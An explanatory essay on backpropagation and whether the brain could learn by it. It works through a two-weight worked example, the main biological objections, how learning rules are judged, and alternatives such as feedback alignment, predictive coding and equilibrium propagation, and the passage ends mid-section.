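# Whether we know enough about how brains learn to judge alternatives to backpropagation

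## What is backpropagation, and why was it thought impossible in a brain?

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for training artificial neural networks, the layered arrangements of simple arithmetic units behind most of today's artificial intelligence. It computes how a small change in the strength of each connection would change the network's error, working backwards from the output to the input, hence the name. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought the method to wide attention, and developers train the strongest AI systems of 2026 with it.

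Neural networks got their name and first designs from the brain, so the success of backpropagation soon led people to ask whether brains learn in the same way. For about thirty years, most neuroscientists thought they could not. Researchers have proposed many other learning rules (formulas or processes that determine how each connection changes with experience), often to find one that a brain could carry out. People disagree about whether we know enough about the brain to tell which of these rules resembles its own, and about whether we need to know that to judge them. Both disputes depend on what backpropagation computes and where it conflicts with the known facts about neurons.

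### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out through a single long fibre, the axon. The cell body, or soma, lies between them. When the combined input reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that runs down the axon. The neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second.

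An axon meets the next neuron at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the most common kind, an arriving spike releases a substance that crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors on the other side. The sending neuron is called presynaptic and the receiving neuron postsynaptic. Some neurons excite their targets, making them more likely to fire, and others inhibit them. A cortical neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a regularity called Dale's law.

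Synapses also differ in strength, and experience changes that strength. Neuroscientists call a lasting increase long-term potentiation (LTP) and a lasting decrease long-term depression (LTD). In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together, and theorists call such rules Hebbian. Later experiments showed that order matters too. In the classic result from cultured neurons, summarised in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a presynaptic spike followed by a postsynaptic one within roughly 20 milliseconds produces LTP, and the reverse order produces LTD. A synapse that follows such a rule responds only to events at its two ends.

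Much of the debate about learning concerns the pyramidal neuron. This excitatory cell is the most abundant neuron in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its basal dendrites spread out near the cell body, or soma, while its apical dendrite is a long trunk that rises towards the surface of the cortex and branches there. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) treats the soma, the basal dendrites and the apical dendrite as separate zones in which the cell can combine different inputs.

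This shape matters because of how cortical areas connect. In vision, for instance, signals run forward from areas near the input from the eyes to later areas, and other axons, called feedback connections, run back. Much of the feedback arrives at the outermost branches of the apical dendrites, the part of the cell electrically most remote from where spikes start. A neuron thus has a separate place to receive signals from later stages of processing, and several theories of learning make use of it.

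### Weights, layers and the loss

An artificial neuron keeps very little of this. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, which stands for the strength of a synapse, and adds up the results. This weighted sum stands in for the whole dendritic tree. The neuron then usually passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Its output is a number, roughly comparable to a firing rate.

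Engineers stack such neurons in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers between them are hidden. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the answer is. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight were nudged. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

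The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection contributed to an error and so how it should change. Whittington and Bogacz, in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child who misnames a letter and is corrected by a parent. The parent supplies only the right name, but the fault may lie in synapses in the visual areas, the speech areas or areas between them, and probably in several at once.

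The problem is easy for an output neuron because the task specifies what it should have done, but the task gives no such target for a hidden neuron. Yet some tasks can't be solved without hidden neurons, and the 1986 paper gives an example. The network receives a pattern across a row of six units, each on or off, and must output whether the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. No single unit carries any evidence about symmetry, so adding up evidence unit by unit can't solve the task. A network with two hidden neurons, given targets only for its output, found a solution by gradient descent after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each hidden neuron, the weights from mirror-image positions had become equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out.

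### The algorithm on two weights

The smallest network with a hidden neuron has one neuron in each layer and two weights. Let the input be x = 1, the weight from the input to the hidden neuron be w₁ = 0.5, and the weight from the hidden neuron to the output be w₂ = 2. The target, or desired output, is t = 2. The network has no activation function, so it is linear. A linear network with two weights can do nothing that a single weight couldn't, but I use one here to keep the arithmetic short.

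The forward pass computes the output and the loss:

- hidden activity: h = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- output: y = w₂ × h = 2 × 0.5 = 1
- loss: L = ½ (y − t)² = ½ (1 − 2)² = 0.5

The loss is half the squared error, as in the 1986 paper; the half is there because it cancels when one takes the slope.

One could find the two slopes by trial. Raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 gives an output of 1.02 and a loss of 0.4802, a fall of about 0.02 for a nudge of 0.01, so the slope is about −2. That takes one extra run of the network for each weight, which is no trouble with two weights and hopeless with a billion. Backpropagation obtains every slope from a single backward pass by means of the chain rule of calculus: if L depends on y, and y depends on h, then the slope of L with respect to h is the product of the two separate slopes. The backward pass starts at the output:

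- slope for the output: ∂L/∂y = y − t = −1
- slope for w₂: ∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- slope for the hidden activity: ∂L/∂h = (y − t) × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2
- slope for w₁: ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × x = −2 × 1 = −2

A neuron's error term is the slope of the loss with respect to its activity. Here the output neuron's error term is −1 and the hidden neuron's is −2. Both are negative because more activity in either neuron would lower the loss. Each weight's slope is the error term of the neuron it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from. The weight w₁ has the steeper slope because its effect on the output passes through the strong weight w₂.

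The network learns by changing each weight in the direction opposite to its slope, in proportion to the slope's size. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.05.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| w₂ | 2 | 2.05 |
| Hidden activity | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Output (target 2) | 1 | 1.435 |
| Loss | 0.5 | about 0.16 |

Calculating from the slopes alone would have given a loss of 0.075. The slopes are exact only at the starting point and change as the weights change, so training uses many small steps.

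Larger networks add two things. A hidden neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, so its error term is a sum over all of them, each one's error term multiplied by the weight that leads to it. And where there is an activation function, the sum is multiplied by the slope of that curve at the neuron's current input. In symbols, with δ for an error term, φ′ for the slope of the activation function and z for a neuron's total input,

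δⱼ = φ′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

where j is the hidden neuron and k runs over the neurons that it feeds. The same formula serves for every layer, however deep the network. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, put the cost of computing all the slopes at about that of one more forward pass, because the algorithm computes each error term once and reuses it for all the weights leading into that neuron.

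Suppose a second hidden neuron is silent on this input and its weight to the output is −1. Its error term is −1 × −1 = +1, so the loss would fall if it were less active, whereas the first hidden neuron should be more active. A scalar teaching signal, which is a single signal sent to all neurons, such as overall reward, cannot express that difference. Backpropagation supplies a vectorized teaching signal, which differs from neuron to neuron according to each one's role. A neuron can still learn from a scalar signal by using correlations between its own activity and the reward. But Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, point out that such learning slows greatly as networks grow, because each neuron's estimate of its own contribution becomes noisier.

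### The case against a biological version

Rumelhart and colleagues ended their paper by conceding that the procedure in its current form "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". Three years later, also in *Nature*, Francis Crick published the critique that later authors most often treat as the starting point for doubts about backpropagation in the brain. Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had turned to neuroscience, granted in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the new algorithms had remarkable properties but found most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his judgment that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation."

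Lists of objections have grown since then, but most of the objections concern locality. A local rule uses only signals available at the connection it changes, and so far as anyone knows, biological synapses have access to no others. In the example, the input, 1, is available at the synapse w₁, but the other factor in w₁'s slope, −2, depends on the target, the output and a different synapse. Al Mubasher and Awad regard locality as the most restrictive constraint.

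The best-known objection is that the change at one synapse depends on the strength of a different synapse. To get the hidden neuron's error term, the algorithm multiplied the output error, −1, by w₂ = 2. But w₂ is the strength of the synapse between the hidden neuron and the output neuron, and the error term is used to change the synapse before the hidden neuron. The theorist Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. A computer can read w₂ from memory a second time. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that local computations in parallel hardware would suffice for their method, which would be true if a connection carried signals both ways with the same strength. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that chemical synapses carry signals only one way, because the transmitter is on one side and the receptors are on the other.

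The error might travel back up the hidden neuron's axon, which Crick thought backpropagation would require if taken at face value. Cells do carry material back along their axons, but Lillicrap and colleagues report that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Alternatively, a separate feedback connection might run from the output neuron to the hidden one. Its strength would also have to be 2, then 2.05 after the first learning step, and it would have to keep matching the forward connection for as long as learning continued. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between cortical neurons are more common than chance would produce, but far from universal. Where they exist, the two strengths do not match precisely in size or even in sign, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025).

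In this network, feedback of the wrong size slows learning, and feedback of the wrong sign makes the loss rise. If the feedback strength is 1 where the forward weight is 2, the hidden error term is −1, w₁ rises only to 0.6, and the loss falls to about 0.30 instead of 0.16. If the feedback strength is −2, w₁ drops to 0.3 and the loss rises to about 0.96. Critics in the 1980s had reason to think that a brain would need an accurate copy of its forward weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed only in 2016 how much less can suffice.

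Another objection concerns timing. The output error of −1 can be computed only after the forward pass has produced an output of 1, and the hidden error term of −2 can be computed only after the output error. Backpropagation therefore runs in two phases, and the earliest layer's weights cannot be updated until signals have travelled up the whole network and back, a constraint computer scientists call update locking. A computer can easily alternate between phases, but Montanari and colleagues observe that biological circuits operate continuously and show no clear division between responding and learning. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) raises a related objection on a longer timescale: engineers commonly separate training a network from using it, and a brain is unlikely to do so.

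Another problem is that the backward pass sends a different kind of signal from the forward pass. The forward pass sends activities, 0.5 and 1, and the backward pass sends errors, −1 and −2. The algorithm computes them differently and keeps them separate, so when the error of −2 reaches the hidden neuron, the neuron's activity stays at 0.5. If the neuron added the error to its activity, as neurons add up their other inputs, its activity would become −1.5, and the slope for w₂ would have the wrong size and sign. Real neurons have one main output channel, the spike train, and a firing rate cannot fall below zero. Under Dale's law, a neuron also cannot excite its target to report one error and inhibit the same target to report the opposite one. A brain could get round these limits, for example with separate cells for errors or with firing above and below a resting rate, but each would be an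 extra mechanism that somebody would have to find.

Backpropagation also requires storing each neuron's activity from the forward pass. The slope for w₂ contains the hidden activity of 0.5, and the slope for w₁ contains the input of 1. If a new input of 3 arrives before the error does, the hidden activity becomes 1.5, and synapses that used the current values would compute slopes of −1.5 and −6 instead of the correct −0.5 and −2. Software avoids this by storing every intermediate value until the backward pass has used it. Networks whose neurons feed back on themselves over time need more storage because, as the 1986 paper already noted, they must keep the history of every unit's output.

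The general formula contains the slope of the activation function, but a spike has no useful slope because a neuron either fires or does not. The example doesn't show this difficulty because its neurons are linear. Whittington and Bogacz count it among the three main problems, though they add that later work has extended backpropagation to spiking neurons. It seems less fundamental than weight transport, since a firing rate averaged over many spikes varies smoothly.

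The target value of 2 also had to come from somewhere, and the neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that "there is no teacher in the brain" who tells every neuron in the motor cortex whether to be on or off. This is a weak objection to backpropagation in particular, because the algorithm needs a target only at the output, and any rule that learns from errors needs one there. Lillicrap and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that a mismatch between what an animal expects and what it then perceives could take the place of the teacher.

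All of these objections concern how a network arrives at −2 and −0.5. None of them rules out that a synapse in the position of w₁ might grow by something like 0.2 after such an error, by some other route. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio allowed for this possibility when he told Quanta Magazine that backpropagation seems impossible for brains "if you take backprop to the letter". Rumelhart and colleagues had also allowed for it in 1986, when, after their concession, they suggested looking for more biologically plausible ways of doing gradient descent.

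## Does judging a learning algorithm require knowing how the brain learns?

The search for more biologically plausible learning rules has gone on for forty years. Many of the people engaged in it present their rules as closer to the brain than backpropagation. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows what the rules ought to be close to. In steps, the objection runs:

1. To say that a rule resembles the brain's learning, one needs a description of the brain's learning.
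2. No agreed description exists.
3. So it is premature to claim that some rule is more brain-like than backpropagation, or that backpropagation is unlike the brain.

This objection counts against both critics and defenders of backpropagation. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) says that backpropagation's feedback system has "no known biological correlate", and then treats the absence of gradients from the brain as a puzzle for neuroscience to solve. But a correlate may exist that neuroscientists haven't found. Someone who models the cortex on backpropagation is missing the same evidence.

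### How much one has to know to compare

Nobody can show that the cortex uses a particular learning rule without knowing which signals reach a cortical synapse and how the synapse changes in response. Rejecting a rule takes much less knowledge, because it is enough to show that the rule needs something the brain lacks. Literal backpropagation can be rejected this way, without a theory of how the brain learns, because it requires weight transport.

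A recent experiment also counts against a simpler idea, that the cortex learns from a scalar teaching signal alone. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave mice a task in which the experimenters had chosen which neurons should be more active and which less. A scalar signal would have affected the dendrites of both groups in the same way whenever the animal's error shrank, but the team found opposite effects. They could reject this idea even though, as they write, how the brain solves credit assignment "remains unknown".

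Any test of a learning rule also tests an assumption about how the rule's signals would appear in a measurement, so a failed test doesn't by itself rule out the rule. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for backpropagation's error signals in recordings of human brain activity. They assumed that these signals would appear as activity passing from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and they did not find that order. They accept that gradient-based learning in the brain remains feasible in theory. A brain that coded its errors in a way scanners can't detect would fail this test but could still be following the gradient.

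Ruling out some learning algorithms also leaves many others possible. Francioni and colleagues themselves point out that nearly all modern machine learning methods use neuron-specific signals, so finding such signals in mice doesn't single out backpropagation.

It is harder to show that one algorithm is more like the brain than another than to rule an algorithm out, because the comparison depends on which similarities count. In the network with two weights, backpropagation raised w₁ by 0.2. If the cortex would also raise it by 0.2 in the same position, backpropagation would match the cortex's change despite conflicting with several known facts about synapses. A rival rule might fit all the known facts but lower w₁. Which of the two is more like the cortex depends on whether we compare procedures or results, and nobody has measured the result in the cortex.

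Step 3 is therefore too strong. We can already say that the brain does not carry out backpropagation's literal procedure. But we can't yet rule out that its synapses end up changing roughly as backpropagation would change them, or rank another rule as more brain-like overall.

### Has somebody already found the description?

Randall O'Reilly, who models the brain at the Astera Institute and the University of California, Davis, rejects the second premise. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, sets three criteria for a sufficient account of learning in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. They correspond to levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982:

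- Computational: the rule must approximate a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm that has proved able to scale to human-level intelligence.
- Algorithmic: known circuits in the neocortex and the structures connected to it must be able to carry the rule out.
- Implementational: there must be a detailed account of how the mechanism works in the chemistry of the cell.

O'Reilly thinks that only backpropagation meets the computational criterion, so the neocortex must approximate it. He also thinks that only one theory of how it does so meets the other two criteria. In this theory, synapses follow a temporal-derivative rule, changing according to the difference between activity during a prediction and activity once the outcome arrives.

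O'Reilly regards the computational criterion, which contains no neuroscience, as the strongest constraint. O'Reilly uses backpropagation as a standard for judging theories of the brain, which reverses the usual procedure. O'Reilly grants that the data on synapses seem to favour Hebbian learning, but calls it "essentially a non-starter" on this criterion because there is no reason to think it can train a network of many layers.

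This argument has some merit, because the neocortex produces human intelligence, so a rule that can't train deep networks is a poor candidate for how it learns. But only algorithms that engineers have already found can meet this criterion, and engineers have mostly looked for methods that run well on digital computers. O'Reilly answers that after so much research, the discovery of anything more powerful looks increasingly unlikely. The brain may not need anything more powerful, though. A rule too weak to train a large network from random starting weights could be good enough for a network that evolution had already partly wired.

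A sufficient account may also be false, since the brain could use a different mechanism that meets the same criteria. The chemical part of O'Reilly's theory requires one enzyme to respond faster than a competing one. The paper states this requirement only conditionally, and the direct support so far is one experiment on synapses outside the living animal. O'Reilly calls the paper's conclusion "deliberately provocative" and the theory a "working hypothesis", and ends by asking for more experiments to test it against its rivals.

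Other researchers treat the matter as open. A month before O'Reilly's paper, Raugel and colleagues called it "a central and yet unresolved question" whether the brain implements backpropagation or an equivalent. They leaned against the idea, concluding that deep networks and brains "likely rely on fundamentally different mechanisms" to learn. Mark Harnett led the team behind the mouse experiment, which *Nature* published in February 2026. He told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that fifty years of studies have revealed many ways to change the strength of a connection, but that the field lacks "a way of understanding how those changes are orchestrated" to produce efficient learning. He thought his team could now begin to find out how closely learning in the cortex resembles backpropagation.

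One 2026 paper concludes that the neocortex approximates backpropagation and another that it probably does something else, so the second premise stands. It may even understate the problem, because the brain may not learn in a single way. O'Reilly proposes the temporal-derivative rule only for slow learning in the neocortex. For fast learning in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and in the cortex's output neurons, O'Reilly accepts a separate mechanism that can link events several seconds apart. Dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, drives learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Backpropagation could turn out to resemble only one of these kinds of learning.

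### What "biologically plausible" tells the reader

Researchers use lists of requirements in place of a full description of how the brain learns. They call a rule biologically plausible if it satisfies the list, so the meaning of the phrase depends on which list they use. Two lists published in 2025 show how much that choice can affect the judgment.

Lv and colleagues set three requirements. The forward and feedback connections must have separate strengths, each synapse must change using local information without a global error signal, and learning must not alternate between a forward and a backward phase. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) keeps these and also requires that neurons communicate in spikes and that error signals be unsigned, giving the size of a surprise but not its direction. Lv and colleagues' own rule fails both added requirements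 because its neurons exchange positive and negative decimal numbers. E-prop, a rule designed for spiking networks, fails the second because its error signals have a sign. The 2025 paper introduces a new rule that meets all five requirements.

The ban on signed errors rests on a 2011 study that found neurons firing at surprising outcomes whether the surprise was good or bad. However, Francioni and colleagues report signed, neuron-specific signals in the dendrites of mice. Both findings can be true if they describe different cells or different parts of a cell, but a rule can then lose a point for having a feature that living cortex appears to have. The ban on global error signals raises a similar doubt, because brains broadcast dopamine to large groups of neurons, and a rule that used it would fail on a strict reading of the ban.

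Lists of requirements also leave things out. The rule that meets all five requirements trains each layer by comparing its response to one example with its responses to the other examples in the same batch. The formula for a single synapse therefore includes sums over the whole layer and over many examples at once. The paper counts this as local. An animal encounters examples one at a time, but neither list requires that a synapse have access to those sums.

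Lists of requirements can contradict one another. *The brain as a blueprint* objects that backpropagation computes exact gradients, because biological learning is not believed to work that way. That objection assumes an answer to the open question of how the brain learns. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia presents the thesis's rule as better for neither computing nor approximating gradients, whereas O'Reilly won't consider a rule unless it approximates backpropagation. O'Reilly's theory also needs two successive states of activity, a prediction and an outcome, so it might fail Lv and colleagues' ban on two-phase learning. O'Reilly would presumably answer that known circuits produce the alternation by themselves, about five times a second. Scardecchia's rule would fail the longer list too, because it leaves spikes and separate populations of excitatory and inhibitory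 neurons for future work.

A rule can thus be plausible in one paper and implausible in the next even if no one has learned anything new about neurons. The lists of requirements still help identify rules that need something a neuron cannot do. They are much less useful for ranking the remaining rules, because a fourth or fifth requirement adds little unless the fact behind it is well established.

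### Which judgments have to wait

The discussion so far has been about whether a learning rule is a good theory of the brain, and the sceptic's objection applies fully to that question. People also judge learning rules as ways to train machines and as sources of ideas for designing them, and those judgments depend much less on neuroscience.

Researchers can judge a learning rule as a training method by training networks with it and measuring how well they do on new data and how much time, memory and energy the training took. This requires no knowledge of neurons. Backpropagation became the standard because of such results, regardless of how well it models the brain. How the brain learns is relevant only where these results are missing. If a rule does well in small networks but nobody has paid to try it in a very large one, its similarity to how the brain learns might be a reason to expect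 success, since the brain is a very large network that learns well. But researchers would first have to show that the similarity exists.

Knowledge of the brain can suggest design ideas without being needed to judge them. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, gave some examples at a panel discussion that MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recorded in October 2023 (CBMM, 2023). Dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, came partly from the thought that real neurons sometimes fail to spike when they should. The rectified linear unit, an activation function that outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input on unchanged, came from colleagues who told Hinton that the S-shaped curve then in use was a poor model of a neuron. Engineers kept both because they worked, and they would have worked just as well if the biology behind them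 had been wrong.

An idea can also match how the brain works and still not help much in practice. Hinton thinks AI will eventually need fast weights, connection strengths that change quickly enough to differ from one example to the next. Current hardware is fast because it applies the same weights to many examples at once, so fast weights bring little benefit on it.

Knowledge of the brain matters more in deciding which methods to try and how long to persist with them. Most new training methods fail at first. Evidence that the brain uses a method is a reason to keep working on it, but the reason is only as strong as the evidence. By 2023 some leading researchers had come to doubt that such reasons were worth much anyway. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, told the same panel that inspiration from neuroscience had perhaps peaked. Hinton no longer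 believed, as he had for fifty years, that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better.

### Does the brain's efficiency point to a better rule?

A common inference is that brains must have a better learning rule than backpropagation, because they learn from less data than artificial networks and use far less energy. If this is right, it bypasses the sceptic's objection, because the brain's results are enough to show that backpropagation falls short, even if nobody knows how the brain learns. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* cites this efficiency among its motives. Raugel and colleagues come close to drawing the inference when they take the mismatch between their network's gradients and brain activity to suggest that a different and "potentially more efficient" way of updating synapses exists.

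But brains and artificial networks differ in much besides their learning rules. An animal is born with wiring that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while an artificial network usually starts from random weights. At the CBMM panel, Hinton complained that people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate can learn from a little data with what an untrained network can learn from the same amount. He said the gap becomes much smaller if the new task is given to a large language model that has already been trained. On this view, people learn quickly because they bring rich prior knowledge to a task, and a machine can have that too. The comparison ignores what it took to acquire that knowledge, since a language model reads far more text in training than any undergraduate. But the undergraduate's starting point also took a long period of evolution to produce, and nobody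 knows how to convert that into an equivalent amount of training text.

Architecture matters too. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, generally needs fewer pictures to learn to recognise objects than a network in which every unit connects to every pixel, even when both are trained with backpropagation. Someone who compared only the results might credit the difference to a better learning rule.

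Children and models learn from different kinds of data as well as different amounts. Raugel and colleagues worked mainly with DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from still images without labels, and they list the lack of a time dimension among their study's limitations. Children see things move and can act on them. The computer vision researcher Pietro Perona argued at the CBMM panel that learners must carry out experiments to understand causes. An infant who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair gets information that no collection of photographs of spoons contains.

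Much of the difference in energy use may come from hardware, which may also determine which learning rule can be used. The abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) contrasts two ways of building a machine that learns. Digital computers use a lot of power, but they can run exactly the same computation on physically different machines. Analog hardware could run on very little power by using the quirks of each device, but it would need a learning algorithm that can use those quirks without a good model of them. Backpropagation needs such a model because it calculates its slopes from the exact weights and activation functions of the forward pass. So the brain may have a different rule because its low-power, irregular hardware can't run backpropagation. In that case, the brain's rule could well be worse than backpropagation.

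Hinton came to suspect that digital systems that use backpropagation, and that can exist in many identical copies, may be "just a better form of intelligence", one that could not evolve because it needs so much energy. His evidence was that they hold much more knowledge than a person does, in far fewer weights than a brain has connections. Like the inference it opposes, this argument doesn't separate the learning rule's effect from that of other differences. Digital models see far more data than a person does, and identical copies can share what each has learned, which is an advantage of digital hardware whatever the learning rule. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to change it while holding the network, data and hardware fixed, which they can do with artificial networks but not with a brain.

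A 2018 argument used how the brain learns to forecast how close human-level AI was. Human brains still outperformed deep learning at many tasks. If they did so using backpropagation, then evolution and engineers had arrived at the same solution, and human-level AI might need little more than further engineering. If evolution could have used backpropagation but had settled on something else, then a better algorithm remained to be discovered, and human-level AI was probably a long way off. The third possibility in the argument was that evolution could never have used backpropagation, just as it could never have given animals wheels. The absence of wheels in animals tells us nothing about how good wheels are, and in this case the brain's method would likewise be no evidence either way.

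The objections to the inference from efficiency apply here too, since a brain without backpropagation might learn more efficiently because of its wiring or its experience. Another reply was that forecasters should ask about gradient descent, because backpropagation is only one way to compute a gradient and the brain might use another. Since 2018, systems trained with backpropagation have overtaken people at many tasks that then seemed to require more than backpropagation, although neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses anything like it.

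## How do the proposed alternatives work, and what would each look like in a brain?

Most of the proposed alternatives to backpropagation still aim at the gradient or at something close to it. Many of them change a synapse by a product of the same form:

Δw = η × (teaching signal at the receiving neuron) × (activity of the sending neuron)

Here η is the step size. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) treats most of the models it reviews as variants of this formula, the delta rule. The sending neuron's activity is available at the synapse, so the rules differ mainly in how a hidden neuron gets its teaching signal.

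These rules usually define a neuron's error as its desired activity minus its actual activity, so a positive error means the neuron should be more active. With this definition, backpropagation gives the output neuron of the two-weight network an error of 1 and the hidden neuron an error of 2.

### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper, keeps backpropagation's procedure but sends the errors back through fixed random connections. A hidden neuron's error is

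eⱼ = φ′(zⱼ) × Σₖ bⱼₖ eₖ

where the random strength bⱼₖ has replaced the forward weight wₖⱼ. This removes the weight transport objection, because nothing has to copy the forward weights.

In the two-weight network, a single feedback strength b replaces w₂ = 2 in calculating the hidden error. With b = 1, the undersized feedback from the earlier example, a step of size 0.1 still lowers the loss to about 0.30. With b = −1, the hidden error has the wrong sign, so w₁ drops to 0.4 and the loss rises to about 0.70.

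If learning goes on in small steps, the network recovers even when b = −1. At each moment w₁ changes in proportion to −e, where e is the output error, and w₂ changes in proportion to e × w₁. The change in w₂ is therefore always −w₁ times the change in w₁, so w₂ + w₁²/2 stays at its starting value, 2.125. Since the output is still too low, w₁ keeps falling and passes zero. The hidden activity is then negative, which makes w₂ fall as well. The loss climbs to about 6.8 before the changes in w₂ start to reduce the error faster than the changes in w₁ increase it. Learning ends near w₁ = −2.43 and w₂ = −0.82, whose product is the target, 2. The forward weight w₂ now has the same sign as b, and the method is named after this drift of forward weights towards the feedback.

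The weights could not have followed that path if the neuron's activity were a firing rate, which cannot fall below zero. The neuron would have stopped firing when w₁ reached zero, and both weights would have stopped changing. A large network is less prone to this problem because roughly half of its random feedback connections have the right sign from the start.

Feedback alignment alone does poorly in deep networks and on hard tasks, according to studies that von Hünerbein and colleagues cite, so later proposals let the feedback connections learn too. In one scheme, the forward weight w₂ and the feedback weight b receive identical updates and both decay slowly, so any initial difference between them fades. But something has to deliver the same update to two separate synapses, which is another form of weight transport. Another scheme uses the random fluctuations in a neuron's activity. These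 reach its targets in proportion to the forward strength, so a feedback synapse can learn that strength from the correlation between the fluctuations at its two ends. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* describes recent work from the University of Bern on aligning connections this way without copying them.

Huh (2026) points out in *The Self-Assembling Brain* that these repairs all start from a backward stream already matched to the forward one, layer by layer, and that none explains how a developing brain would wire it.

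If a brain used plain feedback alignment, feedback synapses would stay fixed during learning while forward synapses gradually became more like them. If the feedback synapses instead changed to match the forward ones, that would be evidence for schemes with learned feedback. If the two sets of synapses were still unrelated after long training, that would be evidence against both kinds of scheme.

### Predictive coding

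Predictive coding began as a model of perception, in which higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower ones. In the version that Whittington and Bogacz describe for learning with a target, predictions run from input to output. Each neuron that represents something, called a value node, has a partner, an error node, which computes the difference between the neuron's activity and the prediction from the layer before. The value nodes then adjust their activity to reduce the errors around them. For the hidden neuron of the small network, the three equations are:

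- errors: e₁ = h − w₁x and e₂ = y − w₂h
- activity: h rises or falls at the rate −e₁ + w₂e₂ until it settles
- weights: Δw₁ = η × e₁ × x and Δw₂ = η × e₂ × h

Without a target, the network settles at h = 0.5 and y = 1, and both errors are zero. Suppose a teacher then holds the output at 2. The prediction was 1, so the output error starts at 1 and pushes the hidden neuron up with a strength of 2 × 1, the weight w₂ times the error. As h rises above 0.5, its own error grows and pushes it back down. The two pushes balance at h = 0.9, where the hidden error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the output error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ grows by 0.04 and w₂ by 0.018.

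Backpropagation would have changed w₁ by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.05. In both methods the hidden error is twice the output error, but here both errors are only a fifth as large because the hidden neuron has already reduced the mismatch by changing its activity. With a step five times larger, w₁ would change by the same amount as under backpropagation, but w₂ would change by nearly twice as much, because its update uses the new hidden activity of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The two methods' updates become more similar as the target's influence on the output weakens.

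Predictive coding removes the objection that the network has nowhere to represent errors. It also needs no signal to indicate whether learning is under way, because the same equations always apply, and without a target the errors vanish and the weights stop changing. The weight transport problem remains, because the output error reached the hidden neuron through a feedback strength equal to w₂. Whittington and Bogacz also note that a prediction must cross 2L − 1 synapses in a network of L layers instead of L − 1, and that the cortex shows no sign of the one-to-one pairing between value and error nodes that the circuit requires.

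Max and colleagues relax the pairing by using two populations of pyramidal cells that may differ in size. Representation neurons send activity forward to other representation neurons, and error neurons send errors back to other error neurons. Each error neuron multiplies the error it receives by the slope φ′, which it gets from neighbouring representation neurons. In their proposal, the error neurons are in the upper layers of the cortex, layers 2 and 3, and the representation neurons are deeper, in layer 5.

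O'Reilly doubts that the cortex could keep such streams apart, because it is so densely interconnected, and adds that in standard predictive coding only errors travel forward beyond the first layer, whereas higher areas clearly carry information about the stimulus. The second objection doesn't apply to the circuit of Max and colleagues, because its forward stream carries representations.

All these versions predict that some cells fire at a mismatch and stop firing as the animal learns to predict the input, while other cells keep responding to it. In the circuit of Max and colleagues, the cells that stop firing should be in layers 2 and 3.

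### Equilibrium propagation

The small network settled into one state without a target and another with it. Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how to obtain the gradient by comparing two such states. Their method applies to any network that settles by lowering some quantity E, called its energy. First the network settles on the input alone, in the free state. Then a weak force of strength β nudges the output towards the target, and the network settles again while lowering F = E + β × loss. The slope for a weight is

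∂L/∂w = limit, as β → 0, of (1/β) × [∂F/∂w in the nudged state − ∂F/∂w in the free state]

Both terms are local in the usual models, because each weight appears in the energy only together with the activities of the two units it connects. The equality is exact only in the limit as the nudge goes to zero.

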